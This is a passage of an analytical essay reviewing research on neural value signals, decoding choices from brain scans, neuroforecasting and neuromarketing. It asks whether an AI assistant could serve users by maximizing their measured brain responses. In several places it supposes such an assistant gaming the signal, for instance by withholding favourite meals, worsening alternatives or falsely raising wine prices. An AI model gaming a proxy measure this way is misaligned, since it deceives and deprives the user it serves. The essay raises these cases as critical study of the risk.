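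Different ways of measuring value also produce conflicting rankings. In classic experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet named a higher selling price for the unlikely one. If people looked up a stored value, their choices and prices should give the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked. Engineers who fitted one decoder to choices and another to prices could get opposite rankings, and they couldn't determine from the brain data which to use.

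The third objection is that a supposed value signal may represent attention, a planned movement, the vigor of a response or the identity of a good. Identity is easy to mistake for value when an experiment has few options. For example, if each neuron responded to three juices with different, arbitrary strengths, a third of the neurons would appear to rise or fall with value by chance, because two of the six possible orders run from worst to best or best to worst.

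Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen the combination. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

Some of these alternatives fit the monkey recordings poorly. A code for identity would not naturally produce slopes that match each monkey's exchange rates, and a movement plan should depend on where the juice appears. In *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) also tested choices between options that required different amounts of effort, and they argue that monkeys still compare the goods rather than the movements. The measurement problem is harder to answer because it would apply to any neuron, however closely its firing seemed to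 track value.

Hayden and Niv also note that some OFC neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, suggest that a network that constructs value would show this mix. In their model, one layer of neurons represents features, such as an item's taste or healthiness, and a second layer combines them into a value. Another part of the brain could recover the value by giving positive weights to some neurons and negative weights to others.

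A sensor that adds up all the activity in a region would mostly lose this information. If 52 of every 100 neurons rise with value and 48 fall by the same amount, all but four cancel out. Pessiglione and Daunizeau put the usual correlation between subjective value and overall OFC activity in their human recordings at only 0.05 to 0.1, which means that one explains at most 1% of the variation in the other. A decoder that uses the pattern within the region can do better, but it needs spatial detail that a home headset lacks.

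### Choosing without values

If people don't choose by comparing values, they might use a rule of thumb such as the "priority heuristic". A diner using it compares two dishes on the most important attribute, perhaps price, and chooses on that basis if the difference is large enough. Otherwise, they compare the next attribute, such as delivery time, without ever adding the attributes together.

Such rules can produce activity that looks like a value signal. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Scouts that find a good site compete with other scouts to recruit followers until one site wins. The number of bees supporting a site would correlate with its quality, although no bee had worked out its overall value.

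The other possibility is that people directly learn a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a set of tendencies to take each action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor-critic system, in which a critic's prediction errors train an actor, may end up with action weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is as good as any. But the weights don't show that the fourth action is equally good, or that the second is better than the first.

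Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. They tended to pick the punishing one, which they had learned to favor, even though the other could only bring rewards. Fixed values can't explain this choice, but values that depend on what else was available could, so the result is stronger evidence against one fixed scale than against values altogether.

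### Whether all goods are comparable

Walasek and Brown go further and argue that there may be no overall scale for the brain to represent. In their view, people compare options by "covering values", standards that apply in a particular context. For example, a hiring committee might compare one candidate who has an h-index (a citation measure) of 62 and a student rating of 4 out of 10 with another who has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The committee can easily say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But according to Walasek and Brown, there is no further quantity, such as "academic quality", for judging whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of student rating.

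If people can't trade one standard off against another, they may fall back on rankings, and rankings can go in circles. Walasek and Brown give the example of three apartments:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Apartment 2 | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Apartment 3 | Worst | Middle | Best |

Suppose a person prefers apartment 1 to apartment 2 for its location and size, apartment 2 to apartment 3 for its location and rent, and apartment 3 to apartment 1 for its rent and size. A decoder of subjective value would give each apartment a number, but no three numbers can represent these preferences, because the first would have to be larger than the second, the second larger than the third, and the third larger than the first.

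One objection is that people make some trade-offs without hesitation. The psychologist Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would surely accept the treatment, which suggests that she can weigh one harm against the other. Walasek and Brown reply that a simple rule could lead to the same choice. But a rule such as "ignore tiny risks" needs a cutoff, and a sensible one would depend on how dangerous the infection is, so choosing it looks like a trade-off too.

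Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. They point to behavior that would be surprising if everyone had a common scale of value, such as people's inconsistency when they put a price on pain relief or health. They also suggest that the brain signal may show how well an option meets whatever standard the person is using at the time. If so, a signal of 7 on a night when the person wants comfort food and a 7 on a night when they want to eat healthily would measure different things.

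### Sripada's defense

Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, replies to both sets of critics and also argues for a common scale, partly because it is more efficient. For example, someone who compares 100 kinds of goods without a common scale would need 4,950 exchange rates, one for every pair. With a common scale, they would need only 100 values. If curry started to make them ill, they could change one number instead of 99.

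The reply to the critics depends on three distinctions. The first is between using a currency to decide and using it to learn. Sripada illustrates the critics' point about policies with rock-paper-scissors. Say that a win pays $1, a loss costs $1 and a tie pays nothing. A player who favors rock will lose to opponents who notice and play paper. After each loss, the learning algorithm makes the losing move a little less likely, and after each win it makes the winning move more likely. Suppose the player eventually makes each move a third of the time. If the opponent now plays paper, the player's average result from rock, paper and scissors is:

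⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (+1) = 0

The same holds for rock and scissors, so no opponent can exploit the player. The player has learned how often to make each move, not what each move is worth. The policy would be the same if every round were played for $1,000, so decoding it perfectly would reveal nothing about how much the player cared.

Sripada answers that the common currency had its effect earlier, during the adjustments. The size of each adjustment depended on the size of the reward, and rewards of different kinds, such as money and a friend's admiration, had to count toward the same total. That total serves as a common currency even if the player never consults it when choosing a move.

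This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it does little to show that the decoder would work. If the currency operates only during learning, a decoder that reads option values at the moment of choice may miss it. Engineers could instead record the brain just after each outcome, but they would then be measuring rewards or prediction errors, not the values of options.

The second distinction is between a currency for options and a currency for the systems that select them. The brain seems to have several decision systems, including one that plans ahead and one that relies on routine. Suppose the planning system assigns a value of 12 to option A and 4 to option B, while the routine system selects B without assigning values. The brain can't compare these outputs directly because they are in different formats. According to Sripada, it can instead compare the value of relying on each system,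 given that system's past accuracy, speed and effort.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a correct choice is worth 10 units. Planning is right 90% of the time and costs 2 units of effort, while routine is right 80% of the time and costs 0.2:

- Planning: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7
- Routine: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 = 7.8

The person follows routine and takes B. If a correct choice were worth 100 units, planning would score higher, 88 to 79.8, and they would take A. Sripada cites experiments that fit this kind of calculation. People planned more when accuracy earned larger rewards, but only in tasks where planning made them more accurate.

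In the low-stakes case, the only option values in the person's brain are 12 for A and 4 for B, yet the person takes B. A decoder of those values would wrongly predict A. A decoder that picked up the 7.8 would measure how worthwhile it is to follow routine, not anything specific to B. An assistant could raise that number by making the user's life more predictable.

Sripada treats rules of thumb similarly, and accepts that people who use them do not choose directly between options by value, but argues that they learn from experience which rules are worth using. So if a user rules out every dish with dairy and then picks the one that will arrive fastest, the brain may assign a value to this way of choosing but not to the chosen dish.

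The third distinction is between a currency that describes choices and one that produces them. In standard economics, a scale of value summarizes a person's preferences, and no such scale fits inconsistent preferences. Sripada defends a scale that the brain uses to make choices, and attention, memory and noise can all affect the value an option gets on it. According to Sripada, inconsistent choices are therefore evidence against the economists' scale but not against the brain's.

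Sripada also sets aside the link between value and pleasure, describing it as complex and possibly dependent on context. This defense supports a currency for choosing among options. Even if Sripada is right on every point, a hedonist would still need separate evidence that a higher value means a more pleasant life.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hayden and Niv accept that people sometimes compute values, and Sripada allows important exceptions and calls the evidence contested. They mainly disagree about how often the brain holds a value for each option at the moment of choice. Engineers would have to answer that question separately for choices about meals, messages and friendships, because evidence from one kind of decision may not apply to another.

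### Value signals in many places

Recent reviews describe value and reward signals as widespread. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of risk, waiting, effort, information search and helping others have found neural representations of subjective value. Sripada's review adds evidence that value-based learning contributes to attention, working memory and action control.

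Some of this spread may come from loose definitions. Zhou and colleagues mention reports of value signals in unexpected areas such as the cerebellum and hypothalamus. But they point out that many experiments vary only one feature of a reward, such as its size, so a neuron that responds to size counts as a value neuron.

Stott and Redish consider three explanations for the remaining signals. The regions could hold copies of the same value, but this is unlikely because the signals differ in detail. Value could adjust activity that has another purpose, as when neurons in the visual system respond more strongly to targets that bring larger rewards. Or the signals could belong to different decision systems, as Sripada's account would predict. In one experiment they discuss, activity in monkeys' ventral striatum predicted the choice before the choice period began, while activity in the vmPFC did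 not.

Stott and Redish add that nobody knows whether these signals have to agree. If the reading from one region rose while the reading from another fell, the assistant's designers would have to decide which one to follow, and averaging the two would only hide that decision.

### How the alternatives change the signal

Even within one region, the signal for an option often depends on what else is available. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes neurons that respond to an option the same way whatever it is paired with, but Hayden and Niv argue that most findings show responses changing with the alternatives.

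In other experiments, monkeys saw one option at a time. Brain responses to the first option followed its value, but responses to the second followed the difference between the two values. Zheng and colleagues warn that researchers use "subjective value" for both quantities, which are equal only when the alternative is worth zero. If a curry is worth 8, the difference is 3 when the alternative is a pizza worth 5, and 7 when it is a stale sandwich worth 1. An assistant that maximized the difference could make the alternatives worse without improving the curry.

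The set of options can also change what people choose. Suppose people are evenly split between job candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A takes votes mainly from A, so the split might become 25% for A, 50% for B and 25% for the new candidate. Critics say this "similarity effect" is inconsistent with a common currency, because a fixed exchange rate between personality and hard work would keep A and B tied.

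Sripada agrees that this rules out a scale that merely summarizes choices, but points to a model of how people make them, in which attention moves between the attributes. When attention rests on hard work, B gains. When it rests on personality, A and the similar candidate both gain and split the wins. The person still adds everything up on one scale, but the totals depend on which other candidates are available. Walasek and Brown think the context changes which standard people apply, and they expect such effects to disappear if an experimenter tells people exactly what to look for. On either account, whoever chooses the set of options has some control over the values.

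Because of range adaptation, an assistant could also raise the measured value of options by changing the range it offers, without improving any of them. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that the sensitivity of offer value cells in monkeys changes with the range of values on offer, but the monkeys' preferences stay the same. The brain must therefore correct for the range somewhere between these neurons and the choice. A decoder reading these neurons would need to make the same correction.

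Suppose a user's dinners are worth between 0 and 10, and a group of neurons fires in proportion to that value, from 0 to 20 spikes. A dinner worth 5 produces 10 spikes. If the assistant stops offering anything worth more than 5, and the neurons adapt fully to the new range, the same dinner produces 20 spikes. A decoder fitted before the neurons adapted would then score that dinner as a 10, so the assistant could get top scores by withholding the user's favorite meals.

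## How well brain activity predicts choices

A decoder that predicts what the user would choose could be useful to an assistant even if the brain has no single value signal. Researchers test for such predictive power by recording people's brain activity while they look at goods, then checking whether the recordings predict their later choices.

### Predicting choices between snacks

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2013). Thirty-five people ate nothing for four hours, then viewed pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, in an fMRI scanner. They knew they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, which gave them a reason to pay attention. They didn't know they would later choose between the snacks.

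After the scan, the researchers surprised participants with a series of choices between pairs of the snacks, and one of the choices might count for real. Eight people had moved their heads too much for their scans to be usable. Of the other 27, the last 17 made 50 choices each, and the researchers used those 17 to test predictions for individuals.

For each person, the researchers fitted a decoder to 48 of the choices and used it to predict the other two, repeating this until they had predicted all 50. Each snack appeared in only one pair, so the predicted choices never involved snacks used to fit the decoder. A scan contains about 45,000 measurements per snack, far too many to fit to 48 choices, so they used LASSO, a statistical method that discards most of the measurements and shrinks the weights on the rest.

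The decoders predicted 61.3% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 44% to 76%. Nine of the 17 people had scores clearly better than chance, averaging 68.2%, while the other eight averaged 53.5%.

The 68.2% figure makes the method look better than it is because it leaves out everyone for whom the method failed. Chance may also have widened the gap between the two groups. Over 50 choices, luck alone typically moves a score by about 7 percentage points. Even if every decoder had a true success rate of 61.3%, the better-scoring half of the 17 people would average about 67% and the other half about 56%. Smith and colleagues found no link between people's scores and their attentiveness, strength of preferences or head movement.

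If an assistant picks whatever has the highest reading, about 29% of the apparent gain is real at 68.2% accuracy, but only about 12% is real at 61.3%.

An earlier version of the experiment gave much higher scores because the decoders could recognize individual snacks instead of detecting value. The first ten participants chose between 200 pairs, so each snack came up several times, and the decoders were right well over 80% of the time. Suppose someone picks crackers over raisins, and raisins over pretzels. Among 45,000 measurements, one will probably happen to be high only for crackers, and another only for pretzels. The decoder can use these to identify the two snacks, learn that crackers rank high and pretzels low, and correctly predict that the person will choose crackers over pretzels. The researchers thought the scores were too good to be true, found the flaw and changed the design.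 A home decoder tested only on the user's regular dinners could pass in the same way, then fail on unfamiliar dishes.

### Calibration and resolution

The snack decoders gave a probability for each choice, such as a 70% chance that the person would take the crackers. Smith and colleagues judged these probabilities by their calibration and resolution. Calibration is how well the probabilities match what happens. Of all the choices predicted with 70% probability, for example, about 70% should turn out as predicted. Resolution is how close the probabilities come to 0% or 100%. A decoder that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it has no resolution. If a decoder always gives 99% but is right only 60% of the time, it has high resolution but is badly calibrated.

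An assistant needs a decoder with good resolution and good calibration. Suppose the assistant orders dinner without asking whenever the decoder gives one option at least a 90% chance of being the user's choice. With poor resolution, the decoder would rarely reach 90%, so the assistant would keep interrupting the user. With poor calibration, the assistant would often order the wrong dinner.

| What the decoders predicted | Average probability given to the predicted outcome | How often it happened |
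|---|---|---|
| Choices of the nine people with above-chance scores | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| Choices of the other eight people | 72.6% | 53.5% |
| Whether a group would rate a new snack above the median | 79% | 73% |
| The same, with a decoder fitted to a different group | 79.7% | 60.3% |

For the first nine people, the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the success rate rose by about 8 points. The most confident fifth of predictions had an average probability of 92.7% and were right 84.4% of the time, so the assistant in the example would be somewhat too quick to order.

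For the other eight, high-confidence predictions were no more accurate than low-confidence ones. This is better evidence than the success rates that the two groups differed, since lucky guesses would raise someone's score without making the high-confidence predictions more reliable. The decoders' confidence was just as high for these eight people as for the first nine, so in practice an assistant could tell which group a user belonged to only by checking its predictions against the user's real choices.

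### Other fMRI results

In 2011, Ifat Levy and colleagues scanned people as they looked at 20 goods, including CDs, DVDs, stationery and lottery tickets. Afterward, the participants chose twice between every possible pair. The researchers used a separate gambling task to locate the value-related parts of each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex (the inner side of the front of the brain, which includes the vmPFC). They then predicted that people would choose whichever good had produced more activity in those areas.

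Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Neural Random Utility* and found that this simple rule was right 55.7% of the time. It was right 83% of the time for the two goods that ranked furthest apart in brain activity, but each person has only one such pair.

Webb and colleagues attribute much of the weak performance to random measurement error, which makes the relationship between brain activity and choice look weaker than it is. The lottery tickets show how severe this error was. Each ticket gave a 50% chance of winning a prize, which ranged from $10 to $30. Participants consistently chose the bigger prize, yet a standard model of the medial prefrontal recordings predicted that raising the prize would increase demand by only about 2%. Correcting for the error raised the prediction to roughly 10%, still far below the preference participants showed.

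Some fMRI studies report higher accuracy. In 2010, Anita Tusche, Stefan Bode and John-Dylan Haynes predicted hypothetical purchases with an accuracy that Webb and colleagues put at more than 75%. According to the study's abstract, as quoted in the blog post *Unconscious Buying*, the predictions were equally accurate for people who were paying little attention to the products. If so, a decoder might work without the user stopping to evaluate anything. But Smith and colleagues note that the study did not test predictions on new products, so some of the accuracy could come from recognizing particular products rather than measuring their value.

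The most useful measurements sometimes come from outside the regions thought to carry value. In the snack study, accuracy fell when the researchers used only the ventral striatum and vmPFC. They suggest that signals elsewhere help because attention and arousal also tend to rise with value. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, partly from a region involved in vision. Any correlated signal can help predict choices, but an assistant that tried to raise the reading might end up making a meal more stimulating or its packaging more striking.

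### EEG and implanted electrodes

EEG matters more for a home device because people could wear it every day. In *Using EEG to predict consumers' future choices* (2015), Telpaz, Webb and Levy showed people products one at a time and later asked them to choose between pairs. When people saw products they later preferred, they had a stronger N200 (a brief voltage change about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears) and a weaker theta rhythm at an electrode near the front of the scalp. Predictions were more accurate when two products produced very different readings. In *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?* (2019), Goto, Lim and colleagues predicted preferences with 71% accuracy overall. Slower, later waves were usually better predictors than the N200.

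These figures are higher than the 61.3% from the snack study, although EEG records deep regions poorly. The experiments used different goods and different tests, so the higher figures don't show that EEG is the better sensor. A choice between something people love and something they dislike is much easier to predict than a choice between two snacks they like almost equally.

The task also matters when EEG studies report very high accuracy. *Intelligent neuromarketing system predicting consumers future choice* reports 98.67% accuracy at telling positive attitudes from negative ones, not at predicting which product someone would choose. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 image system, which was 81% accurate, is closer to what an assistant needs because its decoder learned each user's own judgments. But that test left out images on which the user's two ratings disagreed, which may well have been the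 ones people felt least sure about.

Implanted electrodes might predict choices best because their signal is much cleaner, but surgeons place them where treatment requires, so they could easily miss the scattered sites that carried value signals in Shih and colleagues' snack auction. The patients in that study bid on snacks instead of choosing between two, so the results aren't directly comparable with the percentages above.

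### Whether a scan adds anything to asking

Smith and colleagues did not test whether scans predict choices better than asking people what they like. Participants did rate every snack after making their choices, and they had chosen the higher-rated snack 85 to 90% of the time. That is far above the 61.3% for scans, but the comparison favors the ratings because participants may have adjusted them to match the choices they had just made.

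*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) compared scans with ratings more directly. Thirty people had their brains scanned while they looked at 36 proposed documentaries from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and decided whether to give money to each. They had received $5 to spend, and one of their decisions was actually carried out. The researchers tried to predict the decisions from brain activity, from ratings, and from both together.

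| Study | Brain data alone | Other information alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks (Smith and colleagues) | 61.3% | 85–90%, from the person's ratings | Not tested |
| Documentaries (Genevsky and colleagues, 2017) | 57.8% | 86.4%, from the person's ratings | 85.7% |
| Consumer goods (Webb and colleagues) | 57.9–60.3% | 64.5–65.4%, from the price and Amazon rating | 69.6–71.0% |

Adding brain data to the ratings of the documentaries did not improve the predictions. These ratings also came after the choices, so they may seem more predictive than they are. Still, this is the most direct evidence here on whether brain data improve predictions based on a person's own answers.

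The results for consumer goods are more encouraging. Adding the scans improved predictions by about 5 percentage points over those based on an item's price and average Amazon rating. Webb and colleagues fitted and tested these models on the same choices, but report that the results held up on data they had set aside. However, price and average rating don't measure a particular buyer's tastes, so a scan can improve these predictions without providing any information the buyer couldn't have given.

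Participants in the consumer-goods experiment faced each pair twice and made the same choice both times in about 91% of cases, so their first choice would have predicted their second far better than the scans did. Brain data would have to prove useful for new products, where there are no earlier choices to use.

ERIM's *Using EEG measurements to predict preferences and market success*, a talk announcement from a Dutch management research institute, describes experiments in which adding EEG to a marketing questionnaire made predictions more accurate. How much EEG would help an AI assistant depends on what the questionnaire already asks. A short one might miss things that a few more questions would reveal more cheaply than a headset.

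Brain scans might still improve on predictions from people's answers, because those answers can be biased. Smith and colleagues point out, for example, that people tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. A fair test would ask people for ratings before they knew they would have to choose, scan them, and then offer them real choices between new items. The scans would have added something if ratings and scans together predicted those choices better than ratings alone.

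### Forecasting what a crowd will choose

Brain data look more useful for predicting the choices of groups, a practice known as neuroforecasting. In their 2017 experiment, Genevsky and colleagues also tried to forecast which documentaries would reach their Kickstarter funding targets weeks later. Forecasts based on the volunteers' choices and ratings were 52.9% accurate, no better than chance. Forecasts based on activity in a few chosen brain regions were 59.1% accurate, and those from a model using the whole brain were 67% accurate.

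In a second experiment, with new volunteers and documentaries, behavior predicted funding outcomes with 55.8% accuracy, and activity in the chosen regions did so with 61.1%. But 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would also have been right 61.1% of the time. The researchers describe correcting for this kind of imbalance only when they predicted individual choices. The better evidence from that experiment is that activity in the nucleus accumbens was higher for projects that were later funded.

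Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, asked why brain activity might forecast demand when the same people's choices do not. They used brain scans from two earlier experiments, one on Kickstarter documentaries and one on YouTube videos, and recruited new participants online to judge the same material. One group of 2,956 people chose between pairs of documentaries. Another group of 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of 32 videos and said whether they would keep watching.

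The researchers then measured how much of the variation in online demand they could explain with the volunteers' choices, with activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex, or with both.

| Online group | Volunteers' choices | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Documentaries, the quarter most like the volunteers | 19% | 21% | 36% |
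| Documentaries, the quarter least like the volunteers | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |

The volunteers were mostly in their twenties. Their choices predicted online demand for documentaries about as well as their brain activity did when the online group resembled them in age, education and other characteristics. When the group didn't resemble them, their choices predicted demand less well, but activity in the nucleus accumbens remained about as useful. Medial prefrontal activity had no clear relationship with online demand in either experiment, although it had helped to predict the volunteers' individual choices.

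The percentages show how well the models fit the 36 documentaries and 32 videos, not how well they would forecast new ones. The brain models had an advantage because they used two measurements, while the behavioral models used one. The brain models still fit better after a standard correction for this, which lowers their figures to about 21% and 16% and those of the behavioral models to about 7% and zero.

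The scans were not new either, and the documentary ones appear to come from the second experiment in the 2017 paper. One paper reports 35 participants and the other 37, but both analyzed 32. For the videos, the researchers scanned 40 people and analyzed 33. Finally, the online groups were a poor substitute for the real market, since their preferences correlated at only 0.12 with the original Kickstarter outcomes and 0.24 with the YouTube ones.

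### The shared part of a person's response

To explain the results, Genevsky and colleagues divide the value of an option into two parts:

U = V_shared + V_personal

In their account, people first have a quick emotional response, which involves the nucleus accumbens and is fairly similar across people. The medial prefrontal cortex then brings in memories, circumstances and other considerations that differ more between people. A marketer forecasting total sales mostly needs to know the shared emotional response, but an assistant choosing dinner for one person needs to know how that response combines with the person's individual considerations.

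For example, suppose most people find curry more tempting than pizza, but Ana has bad memories of it:

| | Shared part | Ana's personal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Pizza | 4 | +1 | 5 |

Ana would choose pizza. A decoder that picked up only the shared part would score curry higher, and an assistant that followed it would keep ordering food that other people like. The personal part might also include things Ana cares about on reflection, such as a promise to stop eating meat. If so, the signal that best forecasts a market could be a poor target for an assistant serving her.

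The evidence for this division is suggestive. Volunteers' nucleus accumbens responses to the same documentary or video agreed more closely than their medial prefrontal responses did. But noisier recordings also reduce agreement, so the medial prefrontal responses may have agreed less partly because they were measured poorly. The nucleus accumbens also seems to carry more than the shared part, since its activity helped predict individual choices in the 2017 experiments.

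Forecasts for groups also benefit from averaging. Combining scans from 30 people cancels out much of the random error and many personal quirks. In the snack study, this helped raise accuracy from 61.3% for individuals to 73% for the group. An assistant with one user can't average over people. It could average many recordings of that user's response to each dish, but this would take longer and would not remove errors that recur in every recording.

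### New people, other days and bigger decisions

A decoder would be much cheaper if engineers could fit it once and sell it to everyone. Smith and colleagues tested something similar by repeatedly splitting their 27 participants into two groups, fitting a decoder to one group and using it to predict the other group's average ratings of new snacks. It was right 60.3% of the time. In the 2017 documentary study, a model that used only brain data predicted the funding choices of people it had not been fitted to with 58.7% accuracy. The fNIRS classifiers that Santaniello and colleagues tested on new people did no better than chance. So some information transfers between people, but less than a personal assistant would need.

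It is less clear whether a decoder would work from one day to the next. In the snack study, people viewed, chose and rated the snacks in one visit, so the study didn't test the decoder on a different mood or a slightly different position in the scanner. Mattoni and colleagues' repeated scans suggest this could be a serious problem, because responses to reward varied a great deal between sessions. An assistant might need the user to make new calibration choices every few days, and it could learn what the user wanted from each of those choices without a scan.

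Researchers have done only limited tests of whether decoders work across different kinds of goods. The snack decoders predicted choices between new snacks, but not between films or friends. The consumer-goods experiment used a single measure of activity to compare unlike things, such as CDs and lottery tickets, and its predictions were 55.7% accurate. Studies that train a decoder on one category and test it on another show that the categories share some of the signal, but a decoder might still wrongly rank a good dinner against an evening with a friend.

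Scanning is less convenient than asking for ratings. It took 55 minutes because participants saw each of the 100 snacks three times, at 11 seconds a showing. They then rated the same snacks by pressing buttons at their own pace. Neuroforecasting can use scans from a small group to forecast a whole market, and Genevsky and colleagues found that 20 to 25 volunteers were enough in their two experiments. A personal assistant would have to scan each user. EEG is cheaper, but the user would still have to put on a cap to provide information that might be available from a rating or a past order.

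Better predictions could be most valuable for major decisions. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, so their past choices reveal little, and their answers to hypothetical questions may be unreliable. But nobody can collect 50 real career choices from one person to fit a decoder. The experiments with real choices involved snacks, small consumer goods and a few dollars for a documentary. The purchases in Tusche and colleagues' experiment were hypothetical.

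Smith and colleagues defend extrapolating to choices that researchers can't observe. They argue that economists do this all the time, and that it is reasonable once the relationship between brain activity and choice has proved stable across many related situations. That seems right in principle, but the stability would have to be shown first. In their own study, the success rate fell from 73% to 60% when the decoder was moved from one group of young adults to another, even though both groups were recruited at the same university and looked at the same kind of snacks. Some of that drop came from training the decoder on fewer people, but the result is still a weak basis for predicting whom someone should marry.

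## What neuromarketing shows about selecting for brain responses

Companies already choose some products and messages partly by the brain responses they produce, a practice called neuromarketing. *Analyzing motivating functions of consumer behavior* lists Microsoft, Disney and Philips among the firms that have explored brain and body measurements of consumers, and Frito-Lay, Yahoo and PayPal among those that have used them to test advertisements. Neuromarketing is the closest thing to a real-world trial of the plan to maximize a person's brain readings. It is a weak version of that plan because people run it instead of an AI, they compare dozens of options instead of millions, and they usually consider other evidence too.

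### The same wine at two prices

The best-known experiment in this field gave people the same wine under different price labels. Hilke Plassmann, Antonio Rangel and colleagues published it in 2008. As Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* describes, 20 volunteers in an fMRI scanner tasted what they believed were five wines. There were really only three, according to Stanford News' *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008):

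| Wine | True price label | False price label |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5 | $45 |
| Second | $90 | $10 |
| Third | $35 | None |

The volunteers thought the researchers were studying how tasting time affects flavor. They reported tasting five different wines and liked those with higher stated prices better. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (mOFC), the part of the OFC nearest the middle of the brain, also rose with the stated price. Earlier research had linked activity there to how pleasant an experience is.

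Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the test with 30 people and again found that a higher price made the same wine more pleasant. In some trials the participants had to pay for the wine with money they had earned in a game. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the price effect was just as large when the wine was free. A week after the scan, the participants also tasted the wine without any price:

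| Price the drinker saw | Average pleasantness rating |
|---|---|
| €3 | 4.19 |
| None | 5.03 |
| €18 | 5.21 |

Most of the difference came from the low price, which made the wine seem worse. The high price added only 0.18 to the blind rating, which could easily be chance. The blind tasting took place on another day, so the comparison is rough.

A field experiment with 140 people gave a slightly different result. Werner and colleagues served three wines from different price ranges (summarized in Nestle, 2021, *Study: how wines taste depends on what you think they cost*). People rated the wines as equally pleasant when they had no price information, but a falsely high price raised the rating of the cheapest one.

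### A better drink or a false belief

Baba Shiv, one of Plassmann's co-authors, told Stanford News that price "can actually affect real quality". A hedonist could agree, and say that the price label improved the experience rather than deceiving the drinker. The drinkers reported more pleasure, and the change in their brain activity makes it less likely that they were just trying to sound sophisticated. Schmidt and colleagues found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and ventral striatum statistically accounted for part of the price effect. They compare the effect with a placebo painkiller, which can reduce pain without containing a drug.

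The other answer starts from what the drinker wanted. Someone who pays $45 for a bottle usually wants better wine than they could get for $5, but in this experiment they would have received the $5 wine. Price isn't a good guide to taste. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed more than 6,000 blind tastings and found that people enjoyed expensive wines slightly less on average, although this did not seem to hold for people with wine training. Plassmann and colleagues also point out that the brain uses the pleasantness of an experience to guide later choices, so a false label could teach someone to keep paying more for wine that is no better.

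Both answers are probably right. The label increased people's pleasure by giving them a false belief, and whether that was good for them depends on whether pleasure is all that matters. The scan is evidence only of the pleasure, and it is incomplete evidence because activity in this region also follows what people expect to enjoy. Marginal Revolution's *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) asks why the researchers didn't just ask people which wine they liked. A scan offers some protection against insincere answers, but it can't show that a price label is false.

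An assistant that maximized mOFC readings would have a reason to put a high price on every bottle. If the readings followed Schmidt's ratings, it could get most of the benefit honestly by hiding the low prices, which would raise the rating from 4.19 to 5.03. But it would still gain another 0.18 by lying, and the readings would not be lower because the price was false.

### Coke, Pepsi and labels that are true

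Most labels are accurate, which makes their effects harder to judge. In 2004, Samuel McClure, Read Montague and colleagues studied Coke and Pepsi with 67 participants, according to Scientific American. The study's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Your favorite taste or your favorite brand* (2005), says that people strongly prefer one drink or the other even though the two are nearly identical chemically. Stanford Law School's *Neuro-Cola* (2008), which covers a talk by McClure, reports that participants were evenly split when they didn't know which drink they were tasting.

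*Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* (Motoki and Suzuki, 2020) adds that participants' choices in the blind test did not match the brand they said they preferred. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the blind choices. When the researchers announced that a drink was Coke, people liked it more, and activity rose in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Announcing Pepsi had no such effect. In a later study, the Coke label did not change the preferences of patients with vmPFC damage, so this region probably helps turn brand knowledge into a preference.

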